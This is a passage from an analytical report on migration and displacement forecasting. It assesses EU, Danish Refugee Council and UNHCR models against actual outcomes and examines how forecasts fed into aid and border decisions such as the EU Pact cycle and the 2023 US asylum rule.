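It is unclear how much anyone has used EUMigraTool since the project ended. *IT tools and methods for managing migration FLOWS*, the final project summary in CORDIS, the Commission's research database, covers the period to September 2023 and lists websites, conferences and policy papers but no organisation that had adopted the tool for regular use. In December 2024 Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos wrote that the tool was ready for use outside testing and that reports based on it came out every six months. But they called the plan for its future use "challenging", because its main users were charities.

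The developers restricted access to approved humanitarian users, and campaigners demanded that the tool be withdrawn. According to Angenendt and colleagues, the Commission and Frontex were both interested in wider use, but the project team refused even though it needed new funding. The restrictions may have prevented misuse, but they also excluded the users with the most money.

### The Commission's models of border crossings

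*A Machine Learning architecture to forecast Irregular Border Crossings and Asylum requests* (Bosco, Minora and colleagues, 2024) combines three machine-learning methods in an ensemble to forecast irregular crossings on the central Mediterranean route, from North Africa to Italy and Malta, and asylum applications in Italy. The inputs include past crossings, past applications and economic data such as consumer prices. The ensemble forecasts crossings up to six months ahead.

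The ensemble reproduced much of the variation in past figures. That alone is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because crossings usually rise in summer and a model can explain much of the variation just by learning the seasons. Bosco and colleagues concluded in their 2025 paper that a purely data-driven approach could not produce consistently accurate forecasts, because it was hard to find inputs that were informative, up to date and not redundant. In early 2023, for instance, political upheaval in Tunisia was followed by record numbers of crossings.

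The 2025 model for five routes replaces most of these inputs with expert judgement. Analysts rate the coming months on each route as 0 (stable), 0.5 (moderately unstable) or 1 (unstable), or choose a number in between. In the historical data, the rating depends on the number of crossings, x, and the standard deviation for that calendar month, s:

- 0 if x is below s;
- 0.5 if x is at least s but below 2s;
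- 1 if x is 2s or more.

The team trains many versions of a neural network to relate crossings to this rating, the year and the season. It keeps 100 of them and removes extreme monthly values. It then builds 10,000 simulated years by drawing each month's value at random from the remaining values. The forecast range runs from the lowest yearly total to the highest.

Bosco and colleagues tested the model on 32 twelve-month periods between February 2021 and August 2024. They had no past expert ratings, so they calculated ratings from the actual crossings and averaged them over each half-year, to imitate experts who are roughly right. They also tried rounding these averages to the nearest of the three ratings, and giving the model the exact rating for every month. The table shows how many of the 32 actual totals fell inside the forecast range.

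| Route | Averaged ratings | Rounded ratings | Exact ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Mediterranean | 30 | 25 | 31 |
| Central Mediterranean | 22 | 23 | 26 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 28 | 31 | 32 |
| Western Balkans | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| West Africa | 20 | 19 | 23 |

In every column, the model's input included information about the outcome it was supposed to predict. If s is 5,000 for a given month, a rating of 1 means there will be at least 10,000 crossings. The test is therefore not a hindcast in the usual sense, and it can't show how accurate the model would be with real experts. None of the three versions simulates experts who expect a quiet year just before a surge.

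The mean absolute percentage errors, between 0.5% and 4% with averaged ratings, are also misleading because Bosco and colleagues measured each miss from the nearest end of the range and counted it as zero if the true total fell inside. A wide enough range would therefore always have an error of zero. On the Western Balkan route, the average miss was 4,936 crossings, but this includes 19 periods counted as zero. In the other 13 periods, the average miss was about 12,000.

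Even with exact ratings, 30 of the 160 totals fell outside the ranges. One likely reason is that the simulation draws each month separately, so high and low months tend to cancel out over a year, while a real surge can last many months. The ranges also mainly show how much the networks' outputs differ, and all the networks can be wrong at once.

Each of the 32 periods also shares 11 months with the next, so together they cover only 43 months. The test trained each model on data up to the month before the forecast began, but Frontex's figures usually appear two to three months late. In practice, a forecast for the next 12 months may have to extend 15 months past the latest data. The team did not compare the model with a forecast of "no change".

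On the West African route, recent crossings were far higher than almost anything in the training data. When the team allowed ratings up to 1.2, the number of totals inside the range rose from 20 to 26. This shows that experts can push the model beyond past experience, but the team chose 1.2 after seeing how high crossings had gone, while an analyst in 2022 would have had to guess the limit.

### Past policy inside the targets

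Someone who flees a war appears in an asylum forecast's data only after reaching a country that registers the claim. In simplified form:

applications = people seeking protection in Europe × share who reach it × share whose claims officials register.

Visa rules, patrols and border closures affect the second factor, and staffing affects the third. Suppose that 100,000 people seek protection and 30% get through. If the war worsens, 150,000 may seek it, but new patrols may reduce the share who get through to 15%. Applications then fall from 30,000 to 22,500, assuming officials register everyone. A model trained only on data about the war and applications would associate more violence with fewer applications.

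The usual link between border crossings and asylum applications broke down for several months after the agreement with Turkey. Border guards detected an average of about 26,700 crossings by Afghans a month in the year before the agreement and about 1,430 a month in the year after. Carammia and colleagues attribute the fall to the agreement. The trend in asylum applications changed visibly only about six months later, perhaps because officials were still registering people who had arrived earlier.

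Patrols affect detection as well as movement, so a model of crossings may partly reflect where Frontex sends its officers. Bosco and colleagues suggest that stronger border controls may explain the fall in Western Balkan crossings in 2023. If so, a model trained on that year's data would carry the effect of those controls into its forecasts, which would be too low if governments later removed the controls.

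DynENet includes one direct measure of asylum policy, recognition rates, because a country that rejects more claims may divert applicants to its neighbours. It has no direct measure of visa rules or patrols, but its training window covers only one year, so data from older policies gradually drop out. The Commission's five-route model uses data back to 2009, which gives it more examples of surges but also mixes periods with many different border policies.

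A model that has learned the effects of past policy can still be useful to an office that has to provide beds next month, because the office needs to know how many people will arrive under current policy. The same forecast would be a poor guide to how many people need protection, or to what would happen if policy changed. Flee is better suited to testing a policy change because a user can close a road in the simulation and see where the agents go, although the result depends on the rules the user has given the agents.

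Registration can also make a forecast look right. Suppose 5,000 people want to apply in one week but offices can register only 4,000. If a forecast of 5,000 leads the government to hire more staff, the offices may register everyone and the forecast will be exact. Without the extra staff, the same forecast would be 25% too high, even though the same number of people needed asylum.

The Commission's model uses expert ratings, which makes its forecasts harder to interpret. Bosco and colleagues list action against smuggling among the factors analysts should consider, so an analyst who expects new patrols might choose a lower rating. If governments then see the low forecast and decide the patrols are unnecessary, crossings may exceed the forecast. To avoid this, analysts would need to record which policies they had assumed.

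### Was SWP right?

Angenendt and colleagues based their 2023 assessment on conversations with 26 people in German ministries, EU institutions, research groups and charities. They found a wide gap between what politicians expected and what the tools could do. They concluded that none of the EU tools was ready for use, and doubted that current technology could give precise numbers of arrivals months in advance. They recommended spending on better data instead of on a succession of new models.

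SWP thought aid agencies' tools had made more progress than European models, partly because their aims were narrower. One example was Jetson, which SWP reported could accurately predict arrivals in 11 of Somalia's 18 regions after two years of work. In a later test by UN Global Pulse, however, the average of past months did about as well as machine learning, so the gap between aid and European models may be smaller than SWP suggested.

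The claim that no EU tool is ready is out of date. At the November 2025 workshop, Claudio Bosco said that the Joint Research Centre had been using its mixed method for two years to produce forecasts for the Commission, and that the results justified using the method in the annual report under the Pact. The asylum agency was also using machine learning in its own process.

EMN Luxembourg & EMN France concluded that few countries were willing to use the new machine-learning models in their national projections. France's interior ministry was building a system to give monthly forecasts for the next two years, but planned to use econometric models and surveys of experts. Its target date for the system was early 2027.

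SWP's doubts about accuracy have held up better. DynENet's good results are for forecasts four weeks ahead, not months ahead. The main published evidence for a one-year forecast is the test in which the ratings came from the outcomes, and even Bosco and colleagues write that regular forecasts of crossings are "still a challenge". The Commission could provide better evidence with fairly little effort by publishing its analysts' ratings before each year begins. Outsiders could then run the model with those ratings and again with a neutral rating to see how much the analysts' ratings improved the forecast.

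## Forecasts made in advance, compared with what happened

A live forecast is stronger evidence than a hindcast because nobody can adjust the model after seeing the outcome. It also has to use the data available at the time, including late and provisional figures that agencies later correct. But live forecasts accumulate slowly. Foresight produces one set a year, and a single war can make several countries' forecasts wrong at once.

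Few organisations have publicly scored their live forecasts. The Danish Refugee Council has done so in part. Its March 2023 report lists three major misses and three of the most accurate forecasts for 2022, out of 26 countries. These six include the forecasts for Myanmar, where Foresight predicted 2.0 million displaced people and the Council estimated 2.8 million, and Mali, where the forecast was 651,000 and the estimate 675,000. The Council chose the six after seeing the results, and it had to score them against its own estimates because the official figures were still months away.

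### Three years of global forecasts

The Council's yearly reports also allow a rough check of its global forecasts. In March 2023 it forecast that the number of displaced people from its 26 countries would rise by 1.9 million that year, from about 95 million. A year later it estimated the 2023 total at 101 million, according to CSR.dk's *New Report*, and forecast a further rise of 3.7 million in 2024. The world total rose by 7 million in 2024, according to The Jordan Times' *UN predicts 200,000 Syrian refugees will return from Jordan*. In March 2025 the Council forecast a rise of 4.2 million for that year, according to DevelopmentAid. UNHCR reported in June 2026 that the world total had instead fallen by 5.4 million to 117.8 million, the first fall in a decade.

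| Year | Forecast change | Actual change | Forecast's miss | Miss if "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | +1.9 million | About +6 million | 4.1 million | 6 million |
| 2024 | +3.7 million | +7 million | 3.3 million | 7 million |
| 2025 | +4.2 million | −5.4 million | 9.6 million | 5.4 million |

The Council's forecasts missed by an average of 5.7 million, compared with 6.1 million for a forecast of "no change". Three years are too few for such a small difference to mean much. The comparison is also loose, because the 2023 row uses the Council's own estimates for the countries it covers, while the other two rows compare its forecasts with the world total.

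The 2025 forecast got the direction of change wrong, but its percentage error would still be small. Assuming no change in displacement from all other countries, the forecast implied a world total of 127.4 million, 8% above the actual figure. Foresight's mean error for single countries is higher, at 19%.

The March 2023 report also forecasts displacement for each country, and some of its two-year forecasts can now be checked. For Syria, the Council forecast 13.96 million displaced people at the end of 2024, about 3% more than the 13.5 million implied by UNHCR's later figures. For Sudan, it forecast 4.78 million at the end of both 2023 and 2024. War broke out there a month after the report, and by March 2025 the Council put the number of displaced Sudanese at 12.6 million.

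After missing the surge of 2022 in Ukraine, the Council made the opposite error. It forecast that 13.7 million Ukrainians would still be displaced at the end of 2024. UNHCR's *Forced displacement crises* gives about 9 million for the end of 2025. Only about 720,000 returned home during 2025, so the forecast for the end of 2024 was probably around 4 million too high.

### What the 2025 forecast meant

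The Council said in a press release that wars and attacks on civilians would "drive 6.7 million people from their homes" over two years, including 4.2 million in 2025. Foresight forecasts how many people will be displaced at the end of each year, so the 4.2 million was a net increase after returns, although the wording suggests a forecast of people newly displaced.

Differences in coverage can't explain the miss, even though the forecast covered 27 countries and UNHCR's total covers the world. The Council said that its 27 countries accounted for 93% of global displacement, which leaves about 8.6 million people from everywhere else. For the forecast to have been right, displacement from those other countries would have had to fall by 9.6 million, which is more than the total. It rose in some of them. More than half a million people were newly displaced in 2025 in each of Haiti and Cambodia,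 which are on neither the 2023 nor the 2026 list of countries that Foresight covers.

### New flight or returns?

A forecast of the total number of displaced people can miss because the number who flee or return differs from what was expected, or because the counting changes. UNHCR recorded 14.7 million returns in 2025, 50% more than in 2024, which implies about 9.8 million in 2024. If the Council's forecast in effect assumed as many returns as in 2024, the extra 4.9 million would explain about half of the 9.6 million miss. The rest would come from fewer people being added to the count than the forecast implied, either because fewer fled or because some who fled weren't counted. This split is rough because Foresight doesn't forecast returns separately.

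The Council's release gave two-year figures for Sudan and Myanmar, and named Syria, Afghanistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the other countries where displacement would rise.

| Country | Forecast in March 2025 | New flight in 2025 | Returns in 2025 | Change in stock, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | +2.1 million by end of 2026 | 952,700 abroad; hundreds of thousands inside | 3.6 million | Down, probably by about a million or more |
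| Syria | Rise | At least 162,500 inside; some to Lebanon | 3.3 million | Down 2.5 million |
| Myanmar | +1.4 million by end of 2026 | 532,400 inside; 165,400 abroad | 415,200 | Up by roughly 280,000 |
| Afghanistan | Rise | 191,400 abroad | 2.0 million | Down 2.2 million abroad |
| DR Congo | Rise | 9.7 million movements inside | 3.6 million | Down 1.9 million inside |

The changes for Sudan and Myanmar are estimates based on the flows. Down To Earth's Congolese figure for new flight counts movements rather than people.

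Almost all of the forecast error for **Syria** came from returns. The Assad government fell on 8 December 2024, three months before the Council published its forecast. Foresight's yearly indicators could hardly have reflected an event so late in the year, but other forecasters used the news. *Nearly one million Syrian refugees expected to return* (Sankar, 2024) reported that, ten days after the government fell, a senior UNHCR official expected about a million refugees to return by June 2025. In early 2025 UNHCR projected 1.5 million refugee returns and 2 million IDP returns for the year. The actual figures were 1.3 million and 2 million.

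UNHCR's projections for individual host countries were less accurate than the total suggests:

| Returning from | Projected for 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 700,000 | 556,000 |
| Lebanon | 400,000 | 465,600 |
| Jordan | 200,000 | 256,700 |
| Egypt | 25,000 | 25,600 |
| Total | 1,325,000 | 1,303,900 |

The total was within 2% because the overestimate for Türkiye cancelled out the underestimates for Lebanon and Jordan. These projections also had an advantage over the Council's forecast. The Jordan Times reported them after UNHCR published its 2024 total in June 2025, and by then some of the returns had already happened.

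UNHCR's surveys predicted less reliably who would return. The share of Syrian refugees who intended to return within a year rose from under 2% in late 2024 to 27% in January 2025. But UNHCR found that most of the recent returns were by households that had not said they planned to go soon.

The forecast for **Afghanistan** was also wrong about returns, but most of these followed decisions by other governments. On 7 March 2025 Pakistan announced that it was resuming its plan to expel foreigners without legal status, and at the end of July it extended the plan to registered Afghan refugees. Iran declined to renew the papers of more than 2 million Afghans, which expired on 20 March, and expected most of them to leave by 6 July. After Iran's war with Israel in June, more than 40,000 people crossed back into Afghanistan on some days. Most returnees told UNHCR that they had little or no choice.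 Foresight uses data only from the country people have fled, so it could not predict these policies.

In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Council correctly warned of more violence but wrongly forecast that the total number of displaced people would rise. It didn't rise because so many people returned, often after M23 closed the camps around Goma.

The number of refugees and asylum-seekers from **Sudan** rose by 35%, as the Council's warning would suggest. But after the army retook Khartoum in March 2025, the month the Council published its forecast, millions of internally displaced people went home to the capital and nearby states. UNHCR found that refugees often returned because conditions in their host countries were so poor, partly because of aid cuts.

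**Myanmar** is the only one of the five where the number of displaced people probably rose, as the Council had forecast. The rise was about a fifth of the 1.4 million expected over two years, so displacement would have to increase much faster in 2026 for the forecast to come true.

### The April 2026 forecast

In April 2026 the Danish Refugee Council forecast 4.2 million more displaced people by the end of 2027, down from 6.7 million in the previous edition's two-year forecast. The forecast for Sudan fell by a larger proportion, from 2.1 million to 670,000 (Farge, 2026, *Danish Refugee Council warns 4 million more face displacement as aid drops*). Sudan and Myanmar made up more than half of the 2025 forecast, whereas new conflicts are adding to the latest forecast, according to Myanmar Now's *Forced displacements to soar by 4.2 million worldwide by 2027*.

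The forecast left out the war in the Middle East, which began in late February. More recent data would have only partly fixed this, because neither Iran nor Lebanon is on the Danish Refugee Council's list of countries for the 2026 report. If people displaced by that war push the world total up by 4.2 million, the forecast will look exactly right even if it was wrong about every country on the list. It should therefore be scored only on the countries it covered.

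Early figures don't show a rise. UNHCR estimated that the world total at the end of April 2026 was about the same as at the end of 2025, or slightly lower. By mid-May about 550,000 Syrians and 680,000 Afghans had returned home, many because their host countries had become less safe. The number of IDPs in Sudan had fallen by another 200,000. But the forecast runs to the end of 2027, and UNHCR will publish the official figures for that date in June 2028 if it keeps to its usual timetable.

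### Two sudden emergencies

Three weeks before the Rohingya flight of August 2017, UNHCR rated Bangladesh "medium" risk. A single case can't show that this rating was wrong. If "medium" meant a 20% chance, one in five such ratings should be followed by an emergency. To check, outsiders would need UNHCR's ratings for many countries over several years and a definition of "medium". The preparations are easier to criticise, since even a 20% chance of several hundred thousand arrivals might have justified a larger emergency stock.

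Foresight also missed the crisis, though in a hindcast rather than a live forecast. One reason may be that its indicators are national. The Council warned in its 2023 report that the model performs worse when conflict is confined to one part of a country, and in 2017 the violence in Myanmar was concentrated in Rakhine State.

In late February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, UNHCR was planning for up to 4 million refugees. The Council estimated that 7.9 million Ukrainians were abroad by the end of the year. UNHCR's figure was about half that number, but it was far more useful than Foresight's forecast of 0.94 million displaced Ukrainians inside and outside the country. The comparison is weak evidence on whether people forecast better than models, because the planners knew about the invasion and Foresight's data ended before it.

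The EU's response may also have raised the Ukrainian figures. It offered Ukrainians temporary protection without requiring individual asylum claims, which gave people a reason to register and may have encouraged some to leave. UNHCR warns that temporary protection figures can count people more than once if they registered in several countries or registered again after a visit home. The 4 million figure might therefore have been more accurate under stricter rules, but the EU's policy alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

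### How reliable are the outcome figures?

According to IDMC, the fall in the number of IDPs recorded in 2025 may partly reflect less data or changes of source, which it observed in 15% of countries, rather than fewer people being displaced. If surveyors stop visiting a province, analysts can keep using the old count, which misses both new displacement and returns, or drop it, which removes people who are still displaced from the total. IDMC attributes most of the fall to returns, so the number of IDPs probably did fall, but the size of the fall is much less certain.

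UNHCR keeps a separate count of the IDPs it protects or assists. At the end of 2025 that count was 64.2 million, compared with IDMC's 68.7 million. The 4.5 million gap is nearly as large as the 4.9 million fall in IDPs that IDMC recorded during the year.

The differences can matter even more for a single country. UNHCR's (2026) plan for the Democratic Republic of the Congo put the number of displaced people at 8.2 million in September 2025 and expected 9 million by the end of 2026. Without roughly 490,000 foreign refugees, the September figure was about 7.7 million. UNHCR's later summary gives 5.7 million displaced Congolese at the end of 2025. The Goma returns followed M23's advance in January and February, so they are unlikely to explain a fall of 2 million after September. A forecast of 6.7 million would be 13% too low if the true number were 7.7 million and 18% too high if it were 5.7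 million.

For Sudan, even the direction of change depends on the source. The Council's starting figure in March 2025 was 12.6 million, which Arab News' *Why aid agencies are forecasting a sharp rise in forced displacement* (2025) describes as people uprooted since the war began in April 2023. UNHCR's figure for the end of 2025 was 12.9 million, but it includes people displaced before the war. UNHCR's own figures for flight and return point to a substantial fall in displacement, whereas comparing the two totals suggests a slight rise.

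Recorded flows also don't add up to the change in stocks. In 2025, 952,700 people fled Sudan and 651,500 refugees returned, which should have raised the number abroad by about 300,000, but UNHCR's count rose by 983,800. One likely reason is that some returnees had never been counted. Egypt's government reported 1.5 million arrivals from Sudan since the war began, but UNHCR had registered only 834,200 Sudanese there. When an unregistered person goes home, recorded returns rise but the refugee count stays the same. Subtracting recorded returns from recorded flight is therefore a poor way to score a stock forecast.

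### Was the model wrong, or did someone respond?

The forecast can't have caused the 2025 miss by prompting Pakistan to resume its 2023 expulsion plan, because the government announced that decision a week before the Council released the forecast on 14 March. There is also no sign that the forecast led to a large increase in aid that kept people at home. The Council's own release describes sharp aid cuts by the United States, Britain and Germany, and the United States had already ended 83% of its aid agency's contracts.

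But this evidence comes from knowing what governments did and when, not from comparing the forecast with the outcome. If donors had instead doubled their aid in April 2025, the Assad government would still have fallen, Pakistan and Iran would probably still have expelled Afghans, and the world total might still have dropped by more than 5 million. The Council could then have presented its forecast error of 9.6 million as proof that early aid works, and the totals alone could not have disproved that claim.

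A real effect could also be too small to detect in national figures. If mediation had kept 50,000 people at home in one Sudanese state, it would have been a major success there, but it would have changed the national total of about 13 million by only 0.4%, far less than the differences between sources' estimates.

Aid cuts also complicate the scores because they can reduce the total number of displaced people. When food and services run out in a host country, some refugees go home, even to places that are still dangerous. A model trained on the 2025 data with aid as an input might therefore predict less displacement when aid falls. To separate such effects from ordinary forecasting errors, researchers need to estimate what would have happened under a different response, for example by using data from similar places where aid continued.

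## Case documents: how forecasts enter aid and border decisions

This section uses plans, laws and internal reviews because comparing forecasts with outcomes can't show whether anyone acted on a forecast. These documents can show that an organisation issued a forecast and cited it when making a decision. It is much harder to show that the forecast changed the decision, because officials can cite a forecast to support a choice they have already made.

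In all six cases below, an organisation issued forecasts. The evidence that these forecasts changed a decision is strongest for two small aid projects and weak for border policy.

| Case | Did decision-makers cite the forecast? | Did it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Akobo, South Sudan, 2024 | Yes, as a trigger for early aid | Probably, at least for the first steps |
| Dédougou, Burkina Faso, 2024 | Yes | Probably, mainly by speeding up preparations |
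| World Food Programme | Yes, in programme planning | No specific decision is known |
| EU help for member states, 2025 and 2026 | Yes, as the law requires | Not shown, and unlikely for the choice of states |
| US asylum rule, 2023 | Yes, as a justification | Possibly for the starting date, not shown for the rule itself |
| EUMigraTool | No known case | No evidence |

### The plan for Akobo

In Akobo, a town on South Sudan's border with Ethiopia, most displacement comes from fighting between the Lou Nuer and the Murle. Kjærum and Madsen describe how cattle raids, abductions and revenge killings lead to larger attacks. Peace talks stopped the fighting for about a year, but it resumed in late 2022, and clashes that December killed 56 people in four days.

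The Danish Refugee Council wrote its plan with local peace committees, who told it which events usually come before an attack. The plan has three stages:

1. **AHEAD forecasts a rise of 1,000 displaced people.** The Council mobilises staff, assesses needs and identifies the people it would help.
2. **People feel unsafe on the edge of town, or start moving from there into the centre.** The peace committees of the different communities begin a dialogue.
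3. **The dialogue fails, raids and killings increase, and young people mobilise to fight.** The Council steps up the dialogue, warns the communities that may have to flee or take people in, informs other aid groups and moves supplies into place.

The forecast alone therefore leads only to low-cost preparations. Waiting for community signs before doing more is sensible because AHEAD's alarms would often have been wrong in tests, but it makes the forecast's influence harder to isolate. The communities had held peace talks before the pilot, and the committees might have started new ones after seeing the same signs, even without a forecast.

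One of the second-stage signs, families moving into town, is itself a small displacement. Some of the predicted movement may already have happened when the dialogue starts, so even a fully successful dialogue might not prevent all of it.

### What the record of the activation proves

A plan written in advance is fairly good evidence that a forecast mattered, because the Council committed to act at a certain forecast level before it knew what the model would predict. The forecast probably changed the decision about the first-stage staff assessments. The evidence is weaker for the dialogue, the part that could have kept people at home.

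Anticipation Hub's account of the May 2024 activation doesn't include the forecast figure or indicate whether the forecast or the community signs came first. The changes it lists, such as rising violence, are closer to the signs than to a forecast of 1,000 people. The date is also slightly unclear. *Demystifying anticipatory action for displacement* (Easton-Calabria, Huhn and Campo, 2025) places the pilot in 2023, perhaps because it began then and reached its trigger the following year. Huhn leads the Council's work on anticipatory action, so the paper is not an independent account.

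Anticipation Hub also reports that the pilot saved up to €6.60 for every euro spent and avoided costs of up to €600,000. If both figures refer to the same spending, the pilot cost about €91,000. The account doesn't include the method used to calculate the savings, which would require an estimate of how many people would have fled without the dialogue. The World Food Programme (WFP) now cites a similar return as a benefit of the forecasting system, but at least some of the credit for any savings would belong to the peace committees.

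### Why a warning could cause displacement

Kjærum and Madsen worry that people who hear a forecast may flee early or sell their belongings, and then suffer needlessly if the attack never comes. Early flight would also make the forecast look more accurate than it was. In an invented example, AHEAD forecasts 1,500 departures when only 400 people would leave without a warning. If a warning persuades another 1,100 to go, departures match the forecast exactly. The Council might then trust the model more, although the warning caused most of the displacement.

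Their other main fear is that one side in a conflict could learn of the forecast and attack first, to reduce its risk of being attacked. This too would make the forecast self-fulfilling, with much worse consequences. Sharing forecasts with the authorities might help them protect civilians, but would be dangerous where the authorities are taking part in the conflict. Officials might also take a forecast as criticism of their ability to keep people safe, or accuse aid workers of encouraging people to leave.

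The Akobo plan reduces these risks by not warning communities until the third stage. This gives people much less notice. AHEAD forecasts three to four months ahead, but a family that hears nothing until killings are increasing may have only days to prepare.

Easton-Calabria and colleagues also raise the objection that planning help for people on the move could legitimise their displacement. For example, an armed group that wanted to empty a district might point to the supplies along the road as justification. The two published accounts of Akobo do not mention early flight or pre-emptive attacks, but they also do not describe any attempt to look for them.

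### Dédougou and the later pilots

In 2024 the Council forecast that many people fleeing conflict would arrive in Dédougou, in western Burkina Faso. The Council worked with local alert committees to prepare residents for the newcomers, store household goods, find housing sites and draft plans for water and sanitation, according to Easton-Calabria and colleagues. They don't say how many arrivals the Council forecast or how many people came.

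These measures were meant to help people after they arrived, not to keep them at home, so they should distort the forecast's score less than the dialogue in Akobo would. They could still distort it if prepared housing attracted people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

WFP reports that the Council's pilot in Burkina Faso cut the average response time from 80 days to 40. This is the best evidence from either pilot that forecasting changed what aid workers did. But WFP doesn't explain which responses the Council compared, and the pilot also brought EU funding and advance planning, which could have shortened response times without a forecast.

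The Dutch foreign ministry is funding the wider AHEAD programme until December 2027. Anticipation Hub lists AHEAD's action plans as still under development, so the two activations from 2024 remain the only documented ones. Such schemes are rare; Kjærum and Madsen found that only one of the 47 active anticipatory action frameworks reported worldwide in 2023 dealt with population movements.

A trigger doesn't have to use machine learning. The Honduran Red Cross has a plan for people on the move that relies on consensus forecasts. When the forecasts predict a crisis, the Red Cross sends out health workers by bus and distributes medical and psychosocial support kits. An agency deciding whether to adopt AHEAD could compare it with consensus forecasts like these, as well as with a rule such as "no change".

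### The World Food Programme's use of AHEAD

WFP's PREDICT project, which uses AHEAD, aims to show where displacement and the hunger that comes with it are likely to surge. WFP says the forecasts now support its programme planning, but it doesn't name a decision they changed or a forecast level at which it would act. The results it cites are from the Council's pilots rather than its own.

WFP has also published a dashboard of expected displacement over the next three months, which seems hard to reconcile with the caution of the Akobo plan. If the dashboard makes local forecasts public, it could give armed groups the information that Kjærum and Madsen wanted to keep from them. Forecasts for whole provinces would be less risky but less useful for deciding where to send food.

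WFP's own aid could directly affect AHEAD's forecasts, because the model uses food insecurity as an input. If a high forecast leads WFP to send food to a district and hunger there falls, the next forecast may fall too. The lower forecast would be correct while the food kept coming. But the model doesn't include information about WFP's budget. If the money ran out, the forecast would rise only after new surveys found people going hungry, which might be too late for an early response.

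### The EU's yearly cycle

Under Regulation 2024/1351, part of the EU's Pact on Migration and Asylum, a migration projection is a compulsory part of a yearly procedure:

1. The European Commission reports on the 12 months to June and includes a projection for the next calendar year.
2. It decides which member states are under migratory pressure, at risk of it, or facing a "significant migratory situation".
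3. It proposes the size of the solidarity pool.
4. Member states pledge contributions, and their ministers agree on the final pool.

A state under pressure can draw on the pool and doesn't have to contribute to it. A state facing a significant situation can ask to contribute less, and a state at risk gets priority for other EU support. Contributors can take in asylum-seekers, pay money or provide help such as border equipment. Some of the money can go to projects outside the EU that aim to reduce arrivals. The procedure could therefore change the numbers that the Commission projects.

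It could also change how governments count arrivals. Member states supply much of the data, and a state that records more arrivals has a stronger case for receiving help. This gives governments at the EU's external borders a reason to register people thoroughly, which would be good but would make rising figures harder to interpret.

### What the first projection said

The European Commission's *European Annual Asylum and Migration Report (2025)* forecast fewer irregular arrivals on all the main routes in 2026 than in 2024. It gave no numbers, and the Commission has classified the detailed projection, so outsiders can check only the direction of the predicted change.

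Even the direction of the projection is a weak test of its accuracy, because it compares 2026 with 2024. Illegal border crossings fell by 26% in 2025, so they could have risen by as much as 35% in 2026 without exceeding the 2024 total. They fell by more than a third in the first half of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lists nations under migratory pressure as illegal crossings decline sharply* (2026). The projection looks right so far, but a simple forecast that the downward trend would continue would look right too.

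The Commission attributed the expected fall partly to cooperation with countries of origin and transit, stronger border protection and action against smugglers. As with the Commission's route model, the projection could therefore prove too low if governments relaxed those policies in response. According to the report, closer surveillance in Mauritania and Senegal also led smugglers to move departures to Guinea-Bissau, Guinea and The Gambia. If so, a projection for one route depends on what governments do about the others.

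Secrecy may reduce some of this feedback, since smugglers can't respond to figures they haven't seen. In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, the detailed projection is closer to a private prediction than a public one. But officials can still respond to the figures, and secrecy prevents independent researchers from measuring their accuracy.

### Did the projection affect who got help?

The reasons given for the first decisions, in November 2025, mostly concerned past events. *Commission launches first annual migration management cycle*, published by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, reports that the Commission named Greece and Cyprus because of arrivals over the previous year. It also named Italy and Spain, where most people rescued at sea had come ashore.

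The Commission looked further ahead when it listed 12 states as at risk. One reason was that other countries might push migrants across the border in the coming year, according to BNR's *Bulgaria is among the EU countries at risk of migratory pressure*. Yet the projection was that stronger border management would further reduce crossings from Russia and Belarus. For the states on that border, the Commission seems to have acted on what might go wrong rather than on the most likely number of crossings. That is a reasonable way to prepare for emergencies, but it means the forecast probably had little influence.

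The projection was also poorly suited to choosing between states. The Commission looks for states with a disproportionate burden, and its report repeatedly compares arrivals with a country's population and economy. If arrivals fell by a third everywhere, each country's share would stay the same. In November 2026 the Commission again listed Greece, Cyprus, Italy and Spain as under migratory pressure (Euronews, *EU labels Spain, Italy, Greece and Cyprus 'under migratory pressure'*, 2026), although crossings into the EU had more than halved in two years.

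The projection should matter more for the size of the pool, because the regulation requires the Commission to take it into account. But the law also sets a yearly minimum of 30,000 relocations or €600 million, and the Commission kept its proposed figures confidential, according to Agence Europe's *Pact on Migration and Asylum*. For 2026, ministers agreed on 21,000 relocations or €420 million. They may have gone below the minimum because the Pact applied for only about half of that year. Without the Commission's calculations, outsiders cannot tell whether a higher projection would have produced a larger pool.

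The second cycle began on 6 November 2026 (European Commission, *Commission launches second Annual Migration Management Cycle*, 2026). Less than four weeks later, ministers reached a political agreement on the pool for 2027 (Council of the EU, *Pact on migration and asylum*, 2026). The outlook was less uniform than in the first cycle. *Κομισιόν* (Gaveas, 2026), a Greek news report, describes a warning that people would keep arriving from Libya in 2027. Crossings into Greece had fallen by 23% overall, but arrivals in Crete had risen by 105%.

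If Crete now receives more help, the warning may have contributed. But arrivals there had already doubled, so a government looking only at last year's figures would probably have made the same choice. A projection's influence is easiest to see when it contradicts the recent trend, and neither of the first two cycles offers a clear example of this.

### The American asylum rule of 2023

In May 2023 the US government used a projection much more directly to justify a border policy. Title 42, a pandemic order that had let border officers expel people without hearing their asylum claims, was about to end. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice replaced it with a rule called *Circumvention of Lawful Pathways*. The rule made most non-Mexicans who crossed the southern border without permission ineligible for asylum, unless another country on their route had refused them protection or they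 qualified for an exception. People could still book an appointment at an official crossing through a government app.

The departments cited a projection that officers could encounter about 11,000 people a day after Title 42 ended if the rule were not in place. The Border Patrol recorded more than 10,000 a day just before Title 42 ended on 11 May, and about 3,300 a day in June. By December, although the rule was still in force, the number had risen to about 8,000 a day, and that month's total of about 250,000 was the highest on record.

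The projection was more than three times the June figure, but that doesn't make it wrong, because it described a border without the rule, a situation that never occurred. The gap of 7,700 people a day doesn't measure the rule's effect either. The end of Title 42 also restored formal deportations, which carry heavier penalties than expulsions, and some people had probably hurried to cross before the deadline. Mexican enforcement and new legal routes into the United States may have contributed too. The increase by December suggests that whatever caused the fall in June either weakened or was outweighed by other pressures.

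The government cited the forecast in the rule, but it might have chosen the same policy without the forecast. Officials had known for months that Title 42 would end and already wanted fewer people to cross between official entry points. The forecast may have had more influence on when the rule took effect. A new federal rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, but the departments used the expected surge to justify applying this one immediately. A much lower forecast would have made that exception harder to defend.

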